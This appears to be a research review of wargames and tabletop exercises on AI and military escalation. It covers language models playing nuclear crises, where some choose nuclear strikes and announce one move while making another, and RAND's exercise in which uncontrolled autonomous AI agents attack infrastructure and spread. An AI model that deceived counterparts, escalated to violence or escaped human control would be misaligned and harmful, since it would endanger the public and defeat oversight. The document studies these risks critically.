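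RAND's conclusions are fairly modest. The summary uses "may" and "could" for most of its claims about deterrence, and it recommends more wargames, better theory and an assessment of how likely each new weapon is to cause escalation. The claim that speed led to inadvertent escalation is much firmer, but it applies only to this wargame. Wong told her interviewer that before fielding systems, planners should ask whether some are inherently more escalatory.

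Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns analysts against using combat games to answer political questions, such as how to deter a war or control escalation, because combat and politics require different information. RAND designed its game with deterrence in mind rather than simply reusing a combat game, but it still had to work out both whether missiles would hit ships and how governments would interpret each other. Heath considers it exceedingly difficult for one game to do both rigorously.

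### Losing a drone without retaliating

Nobody dies when an enemy destroys an unmanned force, which makes a crisis easier to end but may also weaken deterrence. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has argued in detail for the first effect. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) discussed his experiments on the subject before RAND's report came out.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used a method that addresses one weakness of the RAND game. He put national security professionals into what he calls "comparative wargames", where they faced a crisis in which an opponent shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people aboard. If the crises are otherwise alike, a consistent difference in the players' responses probably comes from the presence of the crew. He then checked the findings with a survey experiment.

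No team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, whereas every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk Lin-Greenberg gave there. He uses the term "remote-controlled restraint" for the idea that leaders who lose a machine have fewer reasons to escalate and face less emotional pressure to avenge it.

The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) connects his research to Iran's shooting down of a US Navy Global Hawk surveillance drone on 20 June 2019, when relations between the two countries were already tense. The article argues that the incident did not become a broader war because the aircraft was a drone. That is plausible, but a single incident cannot show what the United States would have done if a crew had died.

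Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in his book *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflicts more frequent but each one less likely to grow. He does not claim that they make the world more peaceful overall. According to the Boston University account, leaders may start confrontations more readily when they are not risking their own people.

The net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose crewed aircraft produced 10 confrontations, of which 20 percent escalated, while drones produced 30, of which 10 percent escalated. Drones would halve the risk of escalation in each confrontation, but three confrontations would escalate instead of two. These numbers are invented, and others could favor drones.

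The RAND game partly supports Lin-Greenberg. The crisis became much more violent after the first human deaths, and China's earlier attacks on unmanned targets drew a milder response. But the United States and Japan eventually killed a submarine crew after losing only machines, whereas no team in his experiments responded to the loss of a drone with a strike.

The difference may be due to the circumstances in RAND's game, where the allies had lost more than one unmanned vehicle and China was also trying to close Japanese ports. Each loss may have been easy to tolerate, which could have encouraged China to continue until the allies would no longer accept it. Both sides could reasonably have thought they were being careful. A rule that seems safe for a single incident, such as never retaliating for the loss of a drone, may lead to a worse crisis if the opponent comes to rely on it.

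Lin-Greenberg's experiments also test only half of RAND's framework. His drones are remotely piloted, so people make the decisions in both versions of the crisis, and only the presence of a crew changes. His evidence supports RAND's claim that unmanned forces reduce the pressure to retaliate. The experiments do not test whether weapons that decide for themselves cause more escalation, or whether leaders would forgive an attack that an enemy machine carried out without human orders.

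### What later studies add

Later work has strengthened the evidence about losing drones more than the evidence about machine speed. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran as a randomized trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the simulations varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. This design is better for identifying causes, but it tests the effect of uncertainty about AI, not what happens when weapons act faster than people.

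A broader RAND study for the Air Force gives some reason not to blame AI alone. In *Disrupting Deterrence*, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues examined eight emerging technologies and concluded that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, though they saw significant risks where automated systems interact. Their conclusion fits the 2020 game fairly well, since the AI's blockade became dangerous when combined with a territorial dispute, a hostile declaration and a submarine campaign.

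Modern War Institute's *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the debate about AI and deterrence as largely theoretical and speculative, but acknowledges that experimental wargames have provided valuable insights. That fairly describes the argument about machine speed, which the RAND game illustrates and Laird gives reasons for.

Other researchers have turned to what rules might help. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a game developed by Shugart, a retired Navy submarine commander, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution. It is set six years in the future in the South China Sea, where an American carrier group supports the Philippines against China. Both powers deploy large numbers of unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines. Some are controlled remotely by people who have a limited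 view of what is happening around the craft, and others are controlled by AI.

Shugart had noticed that some agreements on avoiding incidents at sea and in the air explicitly cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. Before the game, he drew up possible remedies, ranging from an American statement proposing new norms to extensive negotiations with China.

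## Crisis games with human experts and with language models as players

Schneider also helped run a larger experiment using a crisis game in which an AI weapon kills Chinese fishermen near Taiwan and American officials have to decide what to do next. National security experts played the game, and language models then simulated teams of experts playing it (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine*, 2024). The researchers worked at Stanford University, some of them at the Hoover Institution.

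Other researchers have since let models play whole crises against each other, and some of those games ended in nuclear strikes. The results vary so much between studies that the design of the games probably explains a good part of them.

### An AI weapon near Taiwan

Each team played the deputy officials who advise the president on national security. In the scenario, set in 2026, the United States had promised Taiwan new missiles and up to 1,000 military advisers, and China had rehearsed an invasion of the island. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts then sailed toward the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese warships, coast guard ships and small maritime militia boats crowded around them. The militia fired light weapons at an American helicopter, apparently without hitting it, and the American commander did not return fire. The American crews were overworked, and their existing defenses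 could not respond quickly enough to so many boats and aircraft.

The commander asked to switch on a new AI system that linked all the ships' defensive weapons, told friend from foe and ranked the targets. It could fire by itself or wait for a person to approve. According to the players' briefing, letting it fire by itself would make the ships 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

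In the first of two moves, the teams recommended rules for opening fire. They could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person fired, or leave both decisions to people. The researchers told each team, at random, that the system judged threats correctly either 70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent of the time, and that the crew had either basic or extensive training. If 200 boats surrounded the ships, the less accurate system would misjudge 30 to 60 of them and the more accurate one 2 to 10.

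By the second move, the president had turned the weapon on, regardless of the team's advice. After three days of incidents, the weapon fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The researchers told the teams that it had not performed as intended. In some teams' games, China then claimed control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, while in others it protested, announced exercises and called for calm.

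The game can show how people respond to accidental escalation and whether knowing more about a weapon changes how they would use it. The researchers scripted the misfire, and the first move had no effect on the second, so the game cannot show whether a cautious recommendation would have prevented the deaths.

The latest version of the study, from October 2024, covers 214 experts in 48 teams. China's behavior after the misfire affected their choices, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect. The study had only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still rather worrying, because one would hope officials would treat a weapon that misjudges up to 30 percent of threats very differently from one that misjudges at most 5 percent.

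### Where the models matched the experts

Lamparth and colleagues then ran the game with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which never played against the people. A single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote out a discussion among them, and gave the team's decisions. They ran 80 games for each setup, ten for each combination of accuracy, training and Chinese response.

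Broadly, the models behaved much like the experts. All three responded to China's behavior, none responded to the weapon's accuracy, and only GPT-3.5 responded to the crew's training. But the models and experts agreed less on how often they chose each of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts on this measure.

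The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices but not in others. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets, provided that a person fired. After the misfire, all three more often recommended a surge in weapons production, and GPT-3.5 also tended to recommend activating the civilian reserve or the draft.

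The study's finding that models "can be more aggressive" should be read with some care for the same reason. The researchers scored each team by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions it took from the number of aggressive ones. But in the second move they counted every option except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players. On this measure, GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its simulated discussions grew longer.

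GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's three priorities in the briefing, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. Perhaps the model gave more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list. With the priorities included, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they chose less often to hold fire unless fired upon.

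The simulated discussions were also poor. Each player typically spoke once and agreed with the others, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". When they described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, they found no significant difference in the team's decisions. That is a serious defect in a substitute for human players. The discussions were better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected later models to improve further.

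### Models on both sides of a nuclear crisis

The 2024 paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and several colleagues, including Lamparth and Schneider, had already warned about models that act without people. It put several models in simplified conflict scenarios, where they showed escalatory tendencies and could get into arms races. Those models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly as the start of this line of research.

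In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

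On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then gave a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a list of 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident or an unauthorized act, and only the affected side knew what had happened.

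Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games. Gemini did so in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, an article for the technology site TechSpot, wrote that at least one side used them in 95 percent of games. That is compatible with the lower figures for each model, because it counts games in which either player used them.

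All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step on the list, and the simulation's random accident rule raised that choice to the top step. One of those lower steps was already an "expanded nuclear campaign".

The accident rule may also explain the unintended escalation that Jacobs reports in 86 percent of the games. If that figure counts the accidents Payne built into the simulation, it reflects the simulation's design rather than a failure of the models' judgment. Jacobs takes it to mean that the models chose actions that went beyond what their own reasoning supported.

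Payne's finding about concessions is harder to attribute to the simulation. The models had eight options for giving ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games and 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

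He also infers a lot from the 780,000 words of reasoning that the models produced. He says they attempted deception, formed theories of their opponents' minds, and wrote their strategic assessments "unprompted". But every turn began with a phase in which the models had to assess their opponent, and the rules invited each side to announce one thing and do another. The gaps between what the models announced and what they did are observed behavior. Claude, for example, usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. It is less certain whether the written reasoning explains those choices.

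### A game in which the models backed down

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports very different results from a similar starting point. The crisis was between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. The models set their own aims and could propose any move. Over several turns, they avoided war, although there were demonstrations of nuclear weapons outside combat.

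League and Dawson had expected more escalation after reading Rivera and Payne, so they raised the stakes by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The two countries again resolved the crisis, this time without even a demonstration. When the researchers then gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the border dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives that designers set rather than from the model's disposition. They limit their claims because they ran each version only a few times. If a version had a true nuclear-use rate of 30 percent, three runs would still all end without nuclear use about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), so a few peaceful games are weak evidence of how a hundred would turn out.

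### An artificial Russia that seemed too reasonable

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. In it, 15 defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, an older model than any in Payne's tournament. The institute wanted to find out whether an ordinary commercial model could play a believable adversary, not to test the attachés.

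The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by warships, in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights. On each of the game's five turns, the model had to weigh Russian priorities and the influence of various Russian institutions, with a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. It then gave a single national decision. A gamemaster checked the decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

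The model kept up the pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. In response, some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument. The attachés recognized the mix of legal claims, deniable acts and military posturing as typical of Russia.

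They and four outside experts on Russia found the model's temperament less convincing. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, and it lacked the sudden, disproportionate moves and personal brinkmanship that the experts associate with Vladimir Putin. One expert called it logical and measured, qualities the expert did not always associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this restraint partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to the model's training.

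The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export there, and it based a "safety zone" around the platform on a maritime treaty that has no such provision. The Latvian attaché caught the treaty error during play, but a harried official in a real crisis might have missed it.

This was a single game, and the judges assessed only whether the model's behavior was plausible, since no one could compare it with that of actual Russian leaders in the same crisis. But it is a counterexample to the idea that language models always resort to nuclear weapons.

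### Why the models escalated in some games

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Game | How players chose moves | Goals or limits in the instructions | Nuclear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | From a list | Protect lives, protect ships, avoid escalation | No nuclear option on the list |
| Payne | From a list of 30 | A crisis to win, often before a deadline | Use in most games |
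| League and Dawson, no objective | Freely | None | No use in war |
| League and Dawson, Red given an objective | Freely | Settle the dispute on Red's terms | Use |
| Wolfe | Freely, in a set format | Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | No use or threats |

One explanation for the escalation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that this text contains a great deal about coercion, deterrence and the logic of nuclear war, and much less about de-escalation. One possible reason is that strategists have written at length about how to make nuclear threats believable, while a crisis that officials quietly defuse may leave little text. Panda and Reddie suggest that nuclear strategists should now write with future models in mind.

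Wolfe, however, uses training text to explain the opposite result. She argues that models learn from so much written and theoretical material that they tend to give rational, consensus-style answers. Both claims could be true of different parts of the text, but then something else must determine which part a model draws on in a given game.

The instructions may help explain how far the players escalated. League and Dawson's games turned nuclear after they gave Red an objective, and the escalation penalty at George Mason seems to have encouraged caution. Payne's instructions gave one of the two countries a leader with a high tolerance for risk, so a model that played that leader boldly was partly following its instructions. Even an instruction to avoid escalation may not work as intended alongside other goals, as the president's priorities in the Stanford game show.

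The list of actions may also matter. A list that includes nuclear strikes presents them as ordinary choices, while a player who has to write a move from scratch may never think of one. But the list cannot fully explain Payne's results. Eight of his 30 options were concessions, so a player choosing at random would have picked one about 170 times in roughly 650 actions, but the models never did. Players can also escalate without a list, as Red and Blue did when they used nuclear weapons in a game without a list of actions.

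Another possible explanation is that the games leave out the damage a nuclear war would do. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. The rules could make this worse. In two of Payne's games with deadlines, a nuclear strike on the last turn won the game. The winner did not have to govern a ruined country afterward, so the strike was a good move for a player about to lose. Human players are not in real danger either, but they can picture their own city being hit. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Emery on early US military efforts to replace human players with computer models. The change made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. Those programs had not learned from strategists' writings as language models do, which is slight evidence for this explanation over one based on training text.

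Under the same rules, Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 percent of its games and Gemini in 29 percent. But the gap between the most and least nuclear-prone models, 86 percent against 64, was much smaller than the change in GPT-5.2 when it faced a deadline. On this evidence, the situation mattered more than the choice of model, although Payne's caveat about his scenarios applies here too.

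### Tests that could separate the explanations

League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. They set no goals for the players and let them propose any move. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. They call for researchers to run carefully controlled games many times and to calibrate the AI players before relying on them.

Such a campaign could start with a single crisis and change one feature at a time. Researchers might run it with and without an objective for Red, with a list of actions and with free moves, and with and without a stated cost for using nuclear weapons. Testing three models this way would give 24 combinations, or 1,200 games at 50 runs each. Software could play that many games, but no one could assemble enough officials to do so.

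League and Dawson's hypothesis would look much stronger if certain objectives led every model to use nuclear weapons more often. If one model escalated under every set of instructions, its disposition would be the better explanation. To test whether nuclear use is higher because the game leaves out the consequences, researchers could continue play for ten turns after a strike and make the players deal with the deaths and retaliation.

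The effect of training text is harder to isolate, because outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model from scratch. They could instead take a model released for others to modify and train two copies further, one on histories of crises that ended peacefully and the other on texts about coercion, then have both play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues expect this kind of extra training to shift a model's preferences but not to guarantee its behavior.

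The studies also need human players for comparison. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but it would be more useful to compare them with the rates among human experts playing the same game. League and Dawson point out that wargames give human players a strong bias toward action too. If experts also fired nuclear weapons to avoid losing on the last turn, the game's design would be largely responsible. Only the Stanford researchers gave people and models the same crisis, and their game had no nuclear option.

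Running more games would not make language models a substitute for human experts. Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the human behavior that leads to war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, is more hopeful about using AI to explore where escalation tends to get out of control, so long as human judgment remains central. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a thousand automated games could reveal a path to war that no one had considered, and officials could then play through it themselves.

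### Advice without authority

Schneider worries less about a chatbot launching missiles than about officials following its advice. She and Lamparth wrote a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs called *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, and in their study with the Stanford team, they urge policymakers to be cautious before "following AI-based strategy recommendations". The researchers argue that governments will want to try language models in planning and crisis decisions because the models can approximate human decision-making quickly and at a very large scale.

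The usual reply is that no government is about to let such a model use force. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate nuclear launch to machines. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international consensus on this point and cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Shanahan, the retired general who doubted the story of the drone that killed its operator, is not easily alarmed about rogue machines, but he still thinks only people should make decisions about nuclear weapons.

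The reply is correct but incomplete. It rules out the crudest reading of Payne's results, and none of the models in these games could fire a real weapon. But a model can affect a decision without having the authority to make it. If a president has ten minutes and the only available analysis recommends a strike, the president still decides, but has little basis for rejecting the recommendation. Automation bias would make this worse. Payne and Zhao both think governments will keep control of their nuclear weapons, but they told reporters that commanders could rely more on AI when time is very short. AI Frontiers itself argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

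Slovic and Lin (2026) make a similar case in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that existing AI could amplify the blind spots of the people in charge and overload them with information during a crisis. There is now at least one real case, a false intelligence report in 2026. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats it as more urgent than the imagined disasters.

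Journalists have linked the games to the Pentagon's AI purchases. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, reports that Schneider has run games on AI and escalation for several years, with a scenario set in May 2026 that at first seemed futuristic. Lately, she told Keating, it has "felt a little bit less like science fiction". The article also discusses the Pentagon's efforts to speed up the use of AI to detect threats, identify targets and support commanders' decisions. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026), in The Nation, describes the $200 million awards that the Pentagon announced in July 2025 for each of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The first three companies made the models in Payne's tournament.

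That makes the research relevant, but it does not show that the Pentagon uses those models the way Payne did. Identifying a missile launcher in a photograph is a different task from playing a head of state. Zhao told reporters that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is uncertain how far they use it in actual military decisions. According to the Hoover Institution, a panel that Schneider moderated in October 2025 discussed how AI might stabilize a crisis between the United States and China as well as escalate one.

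One official American game put people and models on the same side. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, describes an April 2025 game that paired six human players with AI agents, each set up to simulate a particular temperament. Its preliminary findings were favorable to conversational AI as a partner for intelligence officers. But the game was about how AI could help with intelligence work, not whether a commander would accept a bad recommendation.

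None of the crisis games described here directly tested whether people would follow an AI adviser's recommendation to make a needlessly aggressive move. Researchers could test this by giving such an adviser to half the teams in a game like Stanford's and comparing how often each group makes the move. The closest evidence is that Stanford's experts made much the same choices whether the AI weapon was fairly accurate or very accurate. That result concerns a weapon rather than an adviser, but it gives little reason to assume that officials will adjust their trust to a system's reliability.

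## RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents (2025)

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players had to advise the president after a deadly cyberattack without knowing whether a government, a terrorist group or a piece of software was behind it. In the crisis games with human players described so far, each team knew which country it faced. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

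The exercises were a research institute's study of a White House decision, not a military plan. RAND initiated the work and paid for it with operating income and gifts. The donors it names include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several also fund work on extreme risks from AI, but RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

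The exercise is part of a series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI could have very large effects but nobody can predict what form they will take. They therefore wanted to find out what officials in a crisis would wish they had prepared. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, described the goal of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". He wrote that the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by about October 2025.

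### A two-hour meeting of the president's advisers

The players acted as members of the National Security Council Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. At the start of each of the two turns, an expert briefed the players, who asked questions and then discussed what to recommend. They were to represent their departments' interests without imitating any real secretary.

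Although RAND also calls them games, these sessions were tabletop exercises, because nobody played China, the terrorists or the AI. RAND kept them to two hours and required no preparation from players so that it could repeat them with different people.

The players' backgrounds varied a lot between runs:

| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
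|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government or still did, and seven of those were current or former principals. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. Those still in government were mostly civil servants, with some political appointees and several military officers. RAND had invited people from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Only the fourth run resembled a real committee, though. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

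RAND first sought officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people in other national security agencies, and then people recommended by invitees or its own AI experts. It wanted a mix of technical and nontechnical people. Even so, people who accept an invitation to an exercise on AGI are probably more willing than the average cabinet secretary to believe that software has started a crisis by itself.

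### What the players knew, and when

RAND set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026, only months after the players met, and told them to assume that technology and world politics had hardly changed. The players therefore could not rely on defenses that did not yet exist.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It had struck cyber-physical systems, meaning machines and equipment that software controls, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world.

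The briefing did not identify the attacker, but it described a government already weighing military options against the suspected states and considering whether to shut down digital systems. The players also received possible courses of action, presented as coming from their staffs. When they discussed a military response or a shutdown, they were therefore partly reacting to the organizers' suggestions. The organizers adjusted the scenario and the options slightly between runs.

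The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and that no one controlled them. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knew their goals, and they did not communicate with the committee. The facilitator asked the players to review their earlier advice and recommend what to do now.

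RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the AI's responsibility for the attack was a premise of the exercise. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, even though it is unclear what form it might take. RAND also decided how far the agents had spread. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, but that judgment depended heavily on how bad RAND had made the situation.

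### Why the identity of the attacker mattered so much

All four groups spent part of the first turn debating attribution, or who had carried out the attack. They could question the expert who briefed them, but they could not examine the malicious code or send an intelligence agency to find out more, so they could only argue about which suspect was most likely.

The players regarded the attack as an act of war if China was responsible. They wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Presumably they feared that the cyberattack was meant to distract Washington while China moved against Taiwan. RAND has built another game around that possibility. In *Inverted Rook* (2026), a video about that game, RAND researchers describe a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that coincides with attacks on American banks, ports and the electric grid.

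If terrorists were responsible, the players thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Cooperation with China would be even more urgent if a rogue AI were responsible, because the two governments would have to lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading. The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces toward the Taiwan Strait to deter China while asking it for close help with computer networks.

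A criminal gang was not one of the main suspects, but an attack by one would probably call for a response closer to that for terrorists. Police and prosecutors would lead, and they would need help from the country where the gang operated. The government would have little reason to mobilize a navy unless another government was sheltering or directing the criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises built around such a case. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members after criminals had exploited FlowGPT, an invented AI model with government backing, to carry out cyberattacks. In such a case, a government knows who runs the model and can press the operator to restrict access to it, an option the Robot Insurgency players did not have.

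Wrongly blaming either China or a rogue AI could do harm. Suppose the advisers think there is a 50 percent chance that China did it, a 30 percent chance that terrorists did and a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI did. If they send the fleet toward Taiwan because China is the most likely culprit, there is a 50 percent chance that they are threatening a country that did not attack them. If a rogue AI was responsible, they will also have antagonized the government whose help they most need. But if they assume a rogue AI did it and share details of their compromised networks with Beijing, they may be showing the attacker which of its methods worked.

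To get around this, the players looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The government could do all of this without accusing anyone, and it would allow more time for an investigation.

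Besides whether AI agents had carried out the attack, the players wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was intentional. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for example, China would be the source of the attack without having ordered it, and its help would be essential to stopping it. If the US president then retaliated, the result would be accidental escalation. In the second turn, RAND avoided most of this difficulty by telling the players that no one controlled the agents.

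### What happens when the answer does not arrive

In Cyber Surprise, another exercise in the series, American intelligence discovers that China has an advanced AI system for cyber operations called LING MAO. The United States begins to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks as the system fixes their vulnerabilities. Cyberattacks then hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points toward Beijing but does not rule out an AI that is no longer under its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

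RAND ran six sessions of Cyber Surprise in 2025. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the results, the players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many favored sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", the same pressure that Laird thought could push a government to strike first.

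The unresolved attribution explains only part of this. The players had a reason to act against LING MAO even if China had not launched the attacks, since the system threatened to give China a lasting advantage. Still, they were prepared to sabotage a rival's system while they were unsure who the attacker was. That is more worrying than any result in the Robot Insurgency report, which does not say which suspect each group favored or whether any group advised the president to act against China before learning who was responsible.

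Commentators have since debated whether a misattributed AI attack could start a war. *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, an article in the newsletter NonZero, appeared in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which at first did not know who was responsible. It imagines a small group using an AI agent to knock out part of the American power grid. Advisers hostile to China blame Beijing on thin evidence, an unwise president shuts off power in Chinese cities, and each side keeps retaliating. The writer did not think this likely within a year or two, but considered it likely enough to deserve serious effort to prevent.

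Shashank Joshi of The Economist disagreed, saying that governments were unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack and that retaliation for cyberattacks had generally stayed limited. A well-known figure in AI policy wrote privately that officials "wouldn't jump to a conclusion". The NonZero writer answered that both replies depended on competent intelligence staff and a president who listens to them.

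The Robot Insurgency players' responses partly support each side. The players did not treat attribution as obvious and asked for better ways to establish it, as Joshi would presumably expect of competent officials. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses. A real committee would face that uncertainty from the first hour, long before investigators had finished.

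### Shutting machines down and striking back

Every group worried about what the attacker might do next and was willing to accept disruption to prevent it. The obvious preventive step was to turn off the machines that could be used as weapons. The players doubted that the government could do this on a national scale and were unsure whether it should. Switching off every connected vehicle and water pump might cause more harm than the attack.

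The players preferred to shut down only the most dangerous or vulnerable systems, but they did not know which ones those were. To find out, the government would need to know what equipment was in use across the country and reach the companies that make and operate it. Some of those companies would be abroad, since many robots are imported. For infrastructure, the players resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which gave them a starting point but no order in which to shut systems down.

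One proposal was to build shutdown switches into such products ahead of time. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, because an attacker who controls a robot's software can make it ignore a command to turn off. In two runs, players also raised security and civil rights concerns. A switch that lets the government stop a dangerous delivery robot could also let the government, or a hacker, stop a protester's car.

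Once the players knew that the agents were acting on their own, every group wanted to attack them but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. A pulse wide enough to be useful against software that had spread worldwide would also disable hospitals, telephones and the power grid, and it would still miss copies of the agents outside its range.

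Players in two runs debated whether to ask civilians to destroy robots and other machines that could hurt someone. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others objected that crowds would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group reached agreement, but both thought the government would need clear public messages whatever it decided. In one run, players noted that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so officials might have no trustworthy way to reach companies, allies or the public.

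All the groups wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance for discussing a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter China and other countries from exploiting the crisis, so the tension between confronting China and working with it remained after the players learned that China was innocent. A warship sent to discourage an opportunistic attack on Taiwan would look much the same to Beijing whether or not Washington blamed China for the cyberattack, so Washington would need a trusted channel to explain the difference.

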